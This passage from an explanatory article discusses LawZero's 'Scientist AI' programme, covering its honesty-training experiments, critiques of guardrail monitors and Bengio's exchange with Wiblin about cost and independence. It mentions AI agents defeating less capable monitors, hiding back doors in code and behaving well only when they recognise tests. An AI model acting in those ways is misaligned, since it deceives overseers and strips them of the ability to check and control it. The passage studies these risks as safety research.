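At the time of the interview, LawZero was planning two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch on contextualised data, then compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. In the other, they would train a larger existing model further with the new objective and measure whether deception falls as training continues. The second method is much cheaper and produces a more capable system, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee, because the theorem assumes that training starts from a random network.

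In early experiments, most of the openly available models the group tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. This makes it hard to tell whether a drop in scores after honesty training reflects a real loss of ability.

### Criticism of the guardrail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the programme directly, using theorems about filters to argue that a Scientist AI placed in front of a more powerful agent can't reliably block every harmful prompt. It also questions why anybody would use the untrustworthy system if a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, as the 2025 programme accepted. The trustworthy guardrail would then have similar abilities and cost about as much to run.

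The theorems are a serious problem for anyone who promises a perfect filter, but Bengio doesn't, and a guardrail that stops most harmful actions would still be worth having. The economic objection is harder to dismiss. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost of computing. He suggested that one specialised in predicting harm could need less computing, but warned that an agent might defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself. The best reply is that a predictor doesn't do an agent's work, and that companies already have agents they won't give up. That justifies the guardrail as a stopgap, but in the long run the objection favours Bengio's own plan to build the agent from the predictor.

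The same paper asks why one Scientist AI should need another to check the experiments it proposes, if both are trustworthy by design. The check is still useful because a proposal can be dangerous even if its source has no goals. The paper also argues that sometimes the only way to learn how harmful an action is would be to carry it out. This applies to new assistants, because their effects on users may appear only after months of use, and even a completely honest predictor can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet.

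*AI Safety* (2026) takes a more favourable view but would not rely on the predictor alone. When a scaffold proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and independent checks and operational controls would back it up. That seems the right way to use a guardrail for a builder, because different kinds of check are less likely to miss the same fault. Wiblin made a similar point about companies that use a model to monitor itself, saying that even a less intelligent guardrail would be independent and less likely to favour the model it was monitoring.

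Wiblin also gave a reason why many safety researchers work on current methods instead. If patching the worst problems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would remove four times as much risk as a perfect method that eliminated the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that people should do both, and that his programme would cost a fraction of what companies spend.

He most urgently asked those companies to stop using AI they can't trust to design its successors. Such an AI could hide back doors in code too complicated for anyone to read fully, and it might behave well in tests only because it recognises them. He estimates that LawZero's full replacement may take "more years than months". The companies' models are already writing much of the code for the next ones.
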